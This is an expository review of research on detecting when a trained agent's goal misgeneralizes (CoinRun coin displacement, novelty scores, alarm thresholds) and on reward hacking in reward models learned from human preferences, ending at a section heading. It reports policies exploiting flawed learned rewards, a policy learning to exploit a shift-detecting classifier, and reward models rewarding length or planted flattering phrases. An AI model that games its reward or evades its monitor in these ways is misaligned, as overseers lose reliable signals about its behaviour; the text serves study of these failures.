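Trinh and colleagues trained the agent with PPO on ordinary levels. They used a second PPO agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, as the expert. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step. They didn't subtract anything from the reward for the expert's time, because the value of that time varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared methods at equal rates of asking for help.

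Five of the methods used the agent's own uncertainty about what to do. For each possible action, the network computes a raw number, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. The agent asked for help when one of these measures passed a threshold:

- the highest probability
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action it had drawn
- the logit of that action
- the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly

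The thresholds were percentiles of the same measures on ordinary levels. For example, with a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent asks whenever it is less confident than it was on 80% of its steps on ordinary levels.

With each of the five measures, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, and the measures worked about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin along the way. This makes sense for an agent that has learned to run right, because a coin in the middle of the level should not make its next action less certain.

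Trinh and colleagues therefore tried scoring the observations instead, with a method called Deep SVDD. It trains a network to map the training observations as close as possible to a single point, and the novelty score is an observation's distance from that point after mapping. They tested the method on the raw picture and on the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. The version with the agent's features did clearly better than the action-based measures, while the version with the picture did only slightly better, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

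However, an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than all five action-based measures and about as well as Deep SVDD. Random requests can help because they come early. At a rate of 10%, the agent has a 90% chance of getting an expert action within its first 22 steps. The version of Deep SVDD that used the agent's features also asked throughout the level, and the researchers found no relation between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so it may have succeeded for the same reason.

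*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. Asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them, and no method came first in more than three. Methods based on the agent's logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. The paper's version of CoinRun changed the difficulty of the levels rather than the coin's position, so these results concern asking for help in general more than noticing a decoupling.

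### Features that leave out the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on levels with displaced coins, to find out how much better a request rule could be. At each step, these policies chose whether the agent or the expert would act. A real designer couldn't train them, because that requires having the test levels in advance. Both policies did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone.

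The policy that received the picture asked for help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% with it absent. The policy that received the agent's features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second policy tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins lay on ledges, so asking there raised the reward even though the policy was not responding to the coin. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that a request rule detects displaced coins.

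Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, no score computed from those features can work. Let φ(x) be the features of a picture x, and let x′ be the same picture with the coin moved. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then for any score s,

$$s(\varphi(x)) = s(\varphi(x'))$$

If the features have lost the information about the coin, changing the novelty score's formula or threshold won't help. The experiment suggests this loss but doesn't quite prove it, since the features might contain a weak trace of the coin that the policy found harder to use than the ledges. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test. The result does fit the earlier finding that a coin in view made no discernible difference to a CoinRun critic's value estimates.

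The same problem occurs with image classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as novel. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Their detector reached only 0.537, because training had never required features that separate dogs from cats.

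They also estimated how well any detector could do with the features of larger networks, by training a linear classifier on familiar and novel images together. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on difficult datasets, though a nonlinear one might have done somewhat better. A very large network pretrained on internet-scale data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Extra features can also make the novelty score less accurate. When Li and colleagues restricted the distance score to the directions that best separated one set of novel images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made the score worse on others. A builder can't tell from the training data alone which features to keep, and so needs another source of information, such as the watch list described earlier.

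### Detectors that ignore the background

Correlates in the training data can make novelty detection worse. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and land birds against water or land, with between 50% and 90% of the birds on their usual background. They then tested whether a detector would recognise backgrounds without birds as novel. The birdless pictures resemble a CoinRun level with no coin at its end, since they contain the correlate without the cause.

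With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detector also accepted 59.89% of empty backgrounds when bird and background were unrelated in training, and 74.39% when they matched in 90% of pictures. The results varied by about 12 points between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The classifiers labelled 93.9% of empty water scenes as waterbirds.

Replacing a score based on the classifier's highest probability with the Mahalanobis distance in feature space helped much more with unrelated pictures, such as house numbers, than with empty backgrounds. With 70% of birds on their usual background, the share of unrelated pictures wrongly accepted fell from 47.53% to 0.80%, while the share of empty backgrounds wrongly accepted fell only from 74.68% to 69.35%.

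Newer detectors try to remove the influence of the background. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the average features of each class. The method assigns every training picture to the nearest average and collects those that land in the wrong class, which often have an unusual background. It then computes separate averages for these pictures. After one more round of sorting within each class, the novelty score is the distance to the nearest average.

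On five datasets with misleading correlates, this method had a mean AUROC of 85.0%, against 80.3% for the best of 11 alternatives. On one of the five, where the detector had to recognise bald men as novel after training on hair colour, it reached only 61.6%. The method also relies on exceptions in the training data, and ordinary CoinRun levels contain none. Builders may find it more useful to know that fine-tuning the feature network on the training task generally made detection worse, so a general-purpose vision network could be a better starting point than the agent's own features.

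Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts*, train a detector to ignore style and respond to what they call core features. They use a pretrained network to find the most important region of each picture and distort that region to create artificial novel examples. A student network then learns to match a teacher network's outputs on normal pictures and to differ from them on the distorted ones. The novelty score is the difference between the two networks' outputs. The AUROC, averaged over 12 pairs of datasets, was 88.3% when the style stayed the same and 76.6% when it changed. The best competing methods reached 83.2% and 63.9%. On Waterbirds with a changed background, however, the new method scored 74.0%, while an older one scored 79.3%.

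These gains don't carry over directly to CoinRun. In the Waterbirds test, land birds counted as normal and waterbirds as novel. Most land birds in training stood on land, but the changed test put every bird on water, and the detector was supposed to accept a land bird there as normal. Yet a land bird on water is a decoupling, and a classifier that relies on the background would get it wrong. A detector that treats the coin as a core feature and the end of the level as style would likewise accept a displaced coin, which is right only if the agent heads for the coin rather than running to the end.

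### A test for each kind of change

A detector can handle unfamiliar values, decoupling and mechanism shift with separate tests on the estimated variables.

| Change | Test | Earliest alarm in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar values | Distance or density of the causes of reward | When the unusual value comes into view |
| Decoupling | Cause given its correlate, or both jointly | When the coin appears away from the end, or the end appears without a coin |
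| Mechanism shift | Reward given its parents | After a reward arrives or fails to arrive |

With just two variables, we can see exactly how the Mahalanobis distance combines the first two tests. Let c be the position of the coin and w the position of the end of the level, both measured from their training averages in standard deviations, with correlation ρ. The squared distance is

$$d^2 = w^2 + \frac{(c-\rho w)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

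The term w² measures how unusual the level's length is, and the other term compares the coin's position with the position expected given where the level ends. With ρ at 0.99, the earlier example of a level three units longer than average scores 9.0 on w² and 0.05 on the other term. The level of average length with its coin one unit to the left scores 0 on w² and 50.3 on the other term. If the positions are normally distributed, a threshold of 6.63 on each term is exceeded by 1% of training levels. Both examples exceed it, the first because of its length and the second because of its coin's position. A builder who knows that the agent copes well with long levels can raise the threshold for w² without making the detector less sensitive to displaced coins.

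When the positions don't follow a normal distribution, a density estimate can replace the distance. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. When they shifted and spread out the recorded values, a density detector had an AUROC of 0.997. Its average over all nine kinds of change was 0.730, compared with 0.649 for the Mahalanobis distance.

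A more accurate density estimate isn't always a better detector, though. Li and colleagues made a density model fit the training features less well, and its detection of novel images steadily improved. A low density shows only that an observation was rare in training. To judge whether it more likely came from somewhere else, we need the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new source})}{p(x \mid \text{training})}$$

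and the training data don't determine the numerator. Estimated causal variables help here because a builder can write down plausible changes to them, such as a coin that is equally likely to be anywhere in the level. It would be much harder to write a formula for the corresponding change in pixels.

For decoupling, the strongest evidence comes from simulated sensor networks. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, imagine an attacker who takes over one of 25 sensors and replaces its readings with plausible ones that have no relation to the other sensors. The sensor's own distribution stays the same. Their test asks whether the distribution of each sensor's reading, given all the others, has changed:

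$$q(x_j \mid x_{-j}) = p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$$

Here p is the old distribution, q is the new one, and $x_{-j}$ is every reading except sensor j's. When the attacked sensor had a mutual information of 0.2 with the rest, the conditional test found 96% of attacks and identified the right sensor, while a test of each sensor separately found none. At a mutual information of 0.01, the conditional test found only 13%. Cases with such low mutual information matter less for an agent, because a correlate that can take the place of the cause of reward in training is usually closely related to it.

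One model of the joint distribution is enough to run this test for every variable, because

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$$

The two logarithms differ only by a term that does not contain $x_j$, so their derivatives with respect to $x_j$ are equal. Kulinski and colleagues compare these derivatives between the old and new data. This took about one-thirtieth as long as comparing the conditional distributions themselves.

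Mittag and colleagues also included a broken correlation among their nine changes, and their best detector found it almost perfectly and without delay. But they created it by shuffling the order of some of the lander's readings, so the lander seemed to jump from place to place. If a coin is moved before the level starts, it stays still during the level, so a detector would not get the extra signal from such jumps.

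For a mechanism shift, a detector compares the reward with the value that its parents predict. If touching the coin always brings exactly 10 points, one touch that costs 10 points is enough. A noisy reward takes longer. Suppose a touch normally fails to bring a reward in 25% of cases, and the failure rate rises to 50%. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up deviations as they occur:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

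Here $e_t$ is 1 if touch t fails and 0 if it succeeds, ν is the usual failure rate of 0.25, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, say 0.125. Each failure adds 0.625 to the sum and each success subtracts 0.375, though the sum can't fall below zero. After the change, the sum rises by an average of at least 0.125 per touch. The agent therefore acts on the old rule roughly 30 times before the sum reaches an alarm threshold of 4, and even the version without noise can't prevent the first mistake.

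### Finding which variable changed

An alarm is more useful if it also identifies what changed. A detector that compares only the positions of the coin and the end of the level can't do this, because separating them changes the distribution of each given the other, whichever one moved. Including more variables helps identify which one it was. For example, if the length of the level still fits the position of its end, then the coin is what moved.

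A causal graph makes this more precise. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, use a test that they credit to earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Budhathoki and colleagues. They combine the old and new data and add a label B that records where each case came from. For each variable $S_i$, they test whether

$$S_i \perp B \mid \mathrm{Pa}(S_i)$$

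Given the values of its parents, a variable should have the same distribution in every data source. If it doesn't, the mechanism that produces the variable has changed.

In CoinRun, the level's length is the parent of both the coin's position and the end's position. Moving the coins changes how the coin's position depends on the length, but not how the end's position depends on it or how the length itself is distributed. The test therefore identifies only the coin's position. If the readings are noisy, the test of Kulinski and colleagues would also flag the length, because the coin's position used to provide information about it. They assume that the sensors don't influence one another, which is reasonable for separate sensors but not for the parts of a level.

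The causal test needs a graph that is accurate enough, and Avery and colleagues first learn theirs with a causal discovery algorithm. This algorithm can make mistakes if two variables always agree in training, as can the search for the causes of reward. A builder who knows how the level generator works could write this part of the graph by hand.

An alternative that doesn't require a graph is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) estimates the size of the shift from how well such a classifier performs, and identifies the changed features by their importance to the classifier. To detect a decoupling, the classifier has to combine features. A linear classifier could fail because the features for the coin and the end of the level may each have the same average as before.

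An agent can detect a change without knowing how to respond to it. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, changed the mass of a simulated walking robot's torso. Simple density models on a fixed vision network reliably distinguished normal conditions from changed ones, but the network was much less useful for distinguishing between kinds of change. Penalising unfamiliar plans and fine-tuning the controller either failed to help or made the robot perform worse under normal conditions. Small correction networks, each trained for one known change, worked better. When no correction has been trained for a change, it is safer for the agent to stop or ask for help.

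### Setting the threshold

The usual threshold is a percentile of the scores on ordinary data. At the 99th percentile, 1% of ordinary steps raise a false alarm. That sounds strict, but over 200 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

To keep the chance at 5% per level, the rate per step would have to be about 0.026%, or one step in 3,900. Real steps aren't independent, since each picture resembles the one before, so false alarms tend to come in runs and affect fewer levels than this calculation suggests. A simpler method is to record the highest score in each ordinary level and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. This limits false alarms to about 5% of ordinary levels without assuming independence. The builder should set the threshold on levels that weren't used to fit the detector.

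Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high if decouplings are rare. Suppose one level in a hundred has a displaced coin, and the detector catches 95% of them. In 10,000 levels, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. People who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

Danesh and colleagues suggest a way to choose a threshold without data from the new setting. They train a weaker copy of the agent on a small number of training tasks. The copy stands in for the agent in unfamiliar conditions, and the fully trained agent stands in for the expert. They try about ten percentiles of the novelty score as thresholds on the training tasks and keep the one with the best result, including the penalty for asking the expert for help. In most of their environments, choosing the threshold under the real test conditions would have improved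 results little, although CoinRun was one of the exceptions. The method also requires a rough estimate of how badly the agent will perform in the new setting. And because the weaker copy has less skill rather than a different goal, the threshold may not work well for detecting goal misgeneralization.

Scoring a batch of levels together gives stronger evidence than scoring one. Suppose coins are out of place in 1% of ordinary levels and in half of the new ones. If an alarm goes off when at least two coins in a batch of ten are out of place, it will go off for 0.4% of ordinary batches and 98.9% of new ones. But the agent may have played all ten levels by then. A batch alarm also shows that the source of the levels has changed, not that the present level is dangerous. A cautious design could stop the agent in any level with a displaced coin and have someone inspect the level generator after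 a batch alarm.

Two hundred frames from the same level provide only one example of where the generator puts coins, because the coin stays in the same place throughout. The extra frames can reduce errors in reading its position, but they don't count as a batch of 200. Kulinski and colleagues had a similar problem with records of household energy use. When they set the threshold as though the readings were independent, the test raised an alarm every time, because energy use changes naturally over time. With a threshold that allowed for these changes, the test caught only 9% of the simulated attacks. After they shuffled the readings into random order, which removed the changes over time, the same method caught 96%.

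Batch size involves another trade-off. In a simulated network where every sensor was related to every other, the method identified 21% of attacked sensors with batches of 200 readings and 76% with batches of 1,000, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 87% to 60%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be slow. In the LunarLander comparison, the detector with the best mean AUROC, 0.874, used several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. It raised its alarm an average of 272 steps after the change, counting runs with no alarm as the maximum of 334. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score from held-out normal data, and most steps after the change didn't exceed it. A detector based on short-term patterns in the readings had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.839 but took 49 steps. For a CoinRun agent, the useful measure of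 delay is whether the alarm comes before the agent passes the coin.

### Testing on paired levels

A detector for displaced coins should respond to them and ignore harmless changes, so the test needs both. A builder could proceed as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 ordinary levels that played no part in fitting the detector or setting its threshold.
2. Make two copies of each level, one with repainted walls and one with the coin moved to another reachable place.
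3. Run the agent on all three versions with the same random seed, and check that the repainted walls really don't change its behaviour.
4. Compare the scores at the same time step in each version, up to the step where the agent reaches or passes the displaced coin.
5. Add a detector that raises alarms at random, at the same rate per step on ordinary levels.

Comparing scores at the same time step matters because some scores rise during an episode even when nothing changes. Mittag and colleagues took unchanged runs and labelled the later part of each as though a change had happened. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, still had an AUROC of 0.812. When they compared changed runs with normal ones at the same time steps, its average AUROC over the nine changes was 0.539, close to chance.

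The random detector guards against a different mistake, which is to treat a high detection rate as enough evidence that a detector works. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps to reach the displaced coin, and random alarms occur on 2% of steps. The chance of at least one alarm before the coin is then 87%, the same as over 100 steps of the ordinary level. A useful detector has to raise alarms more often in the version with the displaced coin than in the other two.

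The builder should report the reward separately. If the agent receives help after an alarm, its reward depends on both how useful the help is and whether the alarm was correct. The policy that asked near ledges earned a high reward for this reason.

### When the encoder misreads the picture

A score on causal variables depends on the accuracy of the encoder that estimates them, and the encoder may fail in the conditions the detector is meant to detect. An encoder trained only on ordinary levels may infer the coin's position from the wall, in which case it would place a displaced coin at the end of the level. Both terms of the Mahalanobis distance would then look normal, and setting the threshold more carefully would not fix this.

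The opposite error causes false alarms. With ρ at 0.99, the term for decoupling passes its 1% threshold when the encoder misreads the coin's position by as little as 0.37 standard deviations. If repainted walls cause errors of that size, the detector responds to wall colour even though wall colour isn't on the watch list. Part of the remedy is to estimate the averages and covariance from the encoder's readings, under as many harmless backgrounds as possible, so that its usual errors count as normal variation. This makes the detector less sensitive to small displacements, but a coin in the middle of the level would still be far from its expected place.

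The studies of image features and CoinRun agents tested networks trained to classify or act, not encoders trained to recover causal variables. They give reason to expect similar failures in such encoders but don't show how often these occur, so builders need to test the encoder they use.

Besides moving the coin, as suggested earlier, the builder can repaint the walls, darken the picture or add unfamiliar enemies, and each time compare the encoder's reading with the true position in the game's memory. These checks show which harmless changes disturb the reading, and they don't require any rewards. If the encoder's outputs have no clear meaning, the builder can follow Li and colleagues and train a classifier on those outputs to separate ordinary levels from levels with displaced coins. If even this classifier does no better than chance on held-out levels, a novelty score based on the same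 outputs is unlikely to work.

Once the agent is running, the true positions may no longer be available. One way to check the estimated variables is to have a decoder redraw the picture from them and compare the result with the original. If the encoder misplaces the coin, the redrawn coin will be misplaced too. The comparison should focus on small regions, since an error in a few pixels hardly changes the average over the whole picture. But Mittag and colleagues warn that networks of this kind can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs too well, so a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the estimates are correct.

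Another check is to run several encoders and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the reading is unreliable. As with the cow and camel classifiers, this check fails if they all learn the same simple feature, such as the wall. Li and colleagues similarly point out that uncertainty over a network's weights shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs remain possible. Training at least one encoder on pictures with the coin pasted in random places would be better, and again requires no rewards.

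The raw picture can still contribute a separate score. Danesh and colleagues trained policies under the test conditions to decide when to ask for help, and these did better in 15 of 19 environments when they received the raw observation as well as the agent's internal features. A builder could treat a high score on the picture as a warning that the encoder's readings may be wrong, and a high score on the variables as a warning about the coin. The agent can carry on if the picture looks unfamiliar because of a change the encoder has already been shown to handle, such as repainted walls. For any other unfamiliar change, the agent should stop or ask for help, even when all the estimated positions look normal.

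## Applying the steps to reward models learned from preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. If the reward model relies on a feature that only correlates with what people want, a policy trained on its scores will learn to produce answers with that feature, even if the policy's training works well.

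### From pairwise choices to a reward

To collect the data, people read a prompt x with two answers, y₁ and y₂, and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers y₁ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

A score lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model then learns to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the scores rise while the answers get worse, researchers call it reward hacking.

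If better answers are always longer in the same proportion, people's choices can't show whether they prefer quality or length, just as ordinary CoinRun levels can't show whether the reward comes from the coin or from reaching the end of the level. Having people compare answers whose length and quality vary separately would solve this.

Such answers don't help if people themselves favour long answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents this bias as an arrow from length directly to the preference label, which makes length a causal parent of the label, though not of the intended reward. If people's choices follow 2q + 0.5ℓ, where q is the quality of an answer and ℓ its length, then a reward model trained on even perfectly varied data gives length a weight of 0.5, so a policy gains as much from four extra units of length as from one of quality. The same applies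 to flattery if people prefer answers that agree with them, and to formatting if a neat list looks more thorough than it is.

### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in simulated robots, where they knew the true reward. They generated recordings of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, and used the true reward to decide which recording in each pair was better. They trained a network to learn a reward from 52,326 such pairs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

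| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures, because the learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, and received a learned reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy that reached the target. Fast rotation correlated slightly with reward in the recordings, and the policy took it to an extreme.

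The feeding robot relied on a real cause of reward, but in the wrong way. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward the signed difference between their positions instead of the distance. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A detector that monitors the spoon's position relative to the mouth could flag such positions as unfamiliar without a list of correlates.

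Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions of training:

- **Distractor features.** In the reaching task, performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and their speeds. Removing these inputs did not help the feeding robot, whose main error involved a real cause.
- **Noise.** When simulated people sometimes chose the worse recording, policies became much worse, although fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong in the sets for which the paper gives a count. Some of the noisy reward models matched or beat the noiseless one on test pairs.
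- **Missing causes.** With no information about the food, the reward model produced a robot that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. It succeeded in 4.0% of trials, against 97.3% when the reward model could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% with the same restricted view.

The worse reward model can even have the higher held-out accuracy. Tien and colleagues used a standard measure of distance between reward functions to compare a reward learned from noisy choices with one learned from clean choices. On the training states, the noisy-choice reward was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the policies later reached, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

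Policies reach such states because training pushes them toward whatever the learned reward overrates. Tien and colleagues measured the shift as the KL divergence, summed in both directions, between the states and actions in the reward model's training data and those of the final policy. In the feeding task, the divergence rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when the reward model couldn't observe the food. But the size of the shift doesn't reliably indicate confusion. In the reaching task with the most data, the noisy reward led to slightly less shift than the clean one, 6.7 compared with 7.4.

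Penalising the shift directly worsened the results. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise states from outside the reward model's training data and reduced the reward by the classifier's estimate of the divergence. The policy apparently learned to exploit the classifier's errors too. A novelty score that detects shift may therefore stop detecting it once a policy is trained against the score.

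On HalfCheetah, however, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the rewards learned from the two larger sets of preferences no longer favoured the bad policy.

### Choosing comparisons that separate cause and correlate

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid tasks with planted features that correlate with reward but don't cause it. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, but a policy can get still water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, a feature such as the colour of a key usually accompanies the goal in training (with 90% probability) but not in the test.

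The IMPEC method uses a limited number of human comparisons, so it selects the recording whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward network's weights. A person compares that recording with a few others to find its place in a sorted list, and the method infers the remaining preferences from the order. For 100 recordings, fewer than 700 comparisons can produce up to 4,950 labelled pairs.

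In a task with lava between the agent and the goal, IMPEC's average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The standard deviation was 2.0 for IMPEC and 12.8 for the ordinary method, which found the right goal in some runs and the wrong one in others. No method did well at finding the correct door. Chen and colleagues consider the statistical evidence for IMPEC fairly weak. The method may also be sensitive to mistaken answers, since one wrong comparison can misplace a recording relative to many others.

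Asking better questions can't help if no recording separates the cause from the correlate. Chen and colleagues included a version of the water task with random obstacles partly for this reason. An obstacle sometimes stops the agent away from the goal, so the recording shows still water without success.

### Penalising a named correlate

Wang and colleagues start from a correlate that the designer can name, such as length. Let Z be the correlate, and T(z) the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had been z. A reward model is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

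$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Training for this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in Z, and it is hard to write a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that is otherwise the same. They therefore enforce a weaker condition, that the score be statistically independent of the correlate:

$$r(T) \perp Z$$

The method groups answers by length and penalizes differences between the groups' score distributions. It measures these differences with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the score, not just the average score.

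A score can be independent of a feature without being invariant to it. Suppose half of all prompts are technical and half casual, and long and short answers are equally common for both. A reward model gives +1 to long answers on technical prompts and to short answers on casual ones, and −1 to all others. Long and short answers each receive +1 half the time, so the score is independent of length. But changing any answer from long to short, or from short to long, reverses its score.

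The condition is necessary only under the causal graph that Wang and colleagues assume, where the part of the answer unaffected by Z is independent of Z. If difficult prompts tend to get answers that are both longer and better, a perfect reward model will give long answers higher scores on average, and the penalty will push its scores to reflect less of those answers' quality.

Their experiment on flattery illustrates the problem. They put "Yes, you are right." before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. Perfect scores, +1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones, would average +0.6 with the phrase and −0.6 without it, so they violate independence. A second version of the penalty compares scores separately within the chosen answers and within the rejected ones, where perfect scores are constant.

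This second version worked better at reducing use of the phrase. After RLHF with an ordinary reward model, 92.7% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. The share fell to 62.6% with the overall penalty and 19.8% with the separate one. On film reviews where one topic was correlated with positive labels, the separate penalty also reduced the bias most, but it lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74% to 56%. The overall penalty raised that accuracy to 88%.

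### Splitting the representation

A penalty of this kind needs a named correlate. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a method called CausalRM that doesn't. A language model turns the prompt and answer into an embedding h, a long list of numbers. An encoder then divides the information in h between a "causal" part z^c, with 128 numbers, and a "non-causal" part z^nc, with 512. Only z^c feeds into the reward. The objective is

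$$\min_{\phi,\alpha,\psi,\eta}\ \max_{\omega}\ \ L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}$$

L_pref is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and L_rec is the error in rebuilding h from both parts together. L_adv is the loss of an adversary with weights ω, which predicts people's choices from z^nc alone. The other weights belong to the language model, the encoder, the reward layer and the rebuilding layer. The adversary is trained to lower L_adv, while the encoder is trained to raise it, which removes information about people's choices from z^nc.

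This divides features by whether they predict people's choices, not by whether they cause the intended reward. If length predicts the choices, the adversary can use any trace of length in z^nc to predict them, so training pushes the encoder to move length into z^c. Only the limit on the information in z^c counteracts this pressure.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless report better results than earlier methods achieved. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets. For dialogue, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on conversations and trained the reward model on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score. In mathematics, the best earlier method was Wang and colleagues' penalty, applied to length.

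| Test pairs | Standard reward model | Best earlier method tested | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar sources | 67.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, new sources | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar sources | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, new sources | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

The language model solved 74.0% of problems from the familiar sources after RLHF with CausalRM, compared with 67.8% after RLHF with a standard reward model.

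To measure sensitivity to length, they grouped correct solutions by length and computed the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 with Wang and colleagues' penalty on length, and 0.14 with a single compressed representation in place of the two parts. Since all the solutions were correct, differences in correctness can't explain the variation in scores. This comparison still tests only whether score is independent of length among correct solutions, so it doesn't show how the score would change if someone lengthened a particular solution.

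Yang and colleagues ran a harder test by planting a phrase. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers in training, and before 30% of both in the test. If they added the phrase to each answer independently, exactly one answer has it in 42% of test pairs. A model that always preferred that answer, and judged the other pairs with 70.6% accuracy, would be right on about 62% of all test pairs. The standard reward model was right on 59.2%, so it may have relied almost completely on the phrase in those pairs. CausalRM was right on 70.6%, 1.7 points lower than without the planted phrase.

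The adversary alone doesn't explain this result, because the phrase did predict people's choices in training. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on this test to 67.3%, and removing both limits on information lowered it to 46.0%. Compression therefore seems to matter more than the adversary, although removing both limits also hurt the model on ordinary mathematics data.

### Whether preference data meet the theorem's assumptions

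Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a learned representation is equivalent to the true causes of reward, up to an invertible transformation. The causes may be mixed with one another, but not with a correlate such as length. The theorem assumes:

1. The embedding is an invertible function of the causal and non-causal features, and the reward depends only on the causal ones and noise.
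2. The data come from several environments that differ only in how the non-causal features arise.
3. Take any set of cases that one can't define by the causal features alone. Its probability must differ between at least two environments.
4. The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
5. The causal features contain everything relevant to the reward and nothing superfluous, and the learned representation also contains everything relevant.

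Ordinary preference data are unlikely to meet these conditions. If the people who compare answers favour long ones, length influences the label and so counts as a cause under the theorem. Developers also usually pool their data without marking environments, and CausalRM's objective has no term that compares them. Condition 4 is therefore an assumption about the result of training that the training does not enforce. Splitting the data by source wouldn't be enough, because prompts about cooking and prompts about weapons differ in what makes an answer good as well as in the style of the answers.

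If the features are continuous, no real collection of data can satisfy Condition 3 as stated. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, and two sources differ only in how widely the lengths spread around 200 words, with half the answers above 200 words in both. A representation that records the quality and whether the answer exceeds 200 words depends on length, yet has the same distribution in both sources. Condition 3 rules this out by requiring sources that differ in the share of answers above 200 words. But for any finite number of sources, one can construct another set of feature values that is equally likely in all of them.

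Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causes from purely observational preferences is still an open problem in general. The support for CausalRM therefore comes from its experiments, and a builder shouldn't treat z^c as a verified list of causes.

### Hacked answers as outliers

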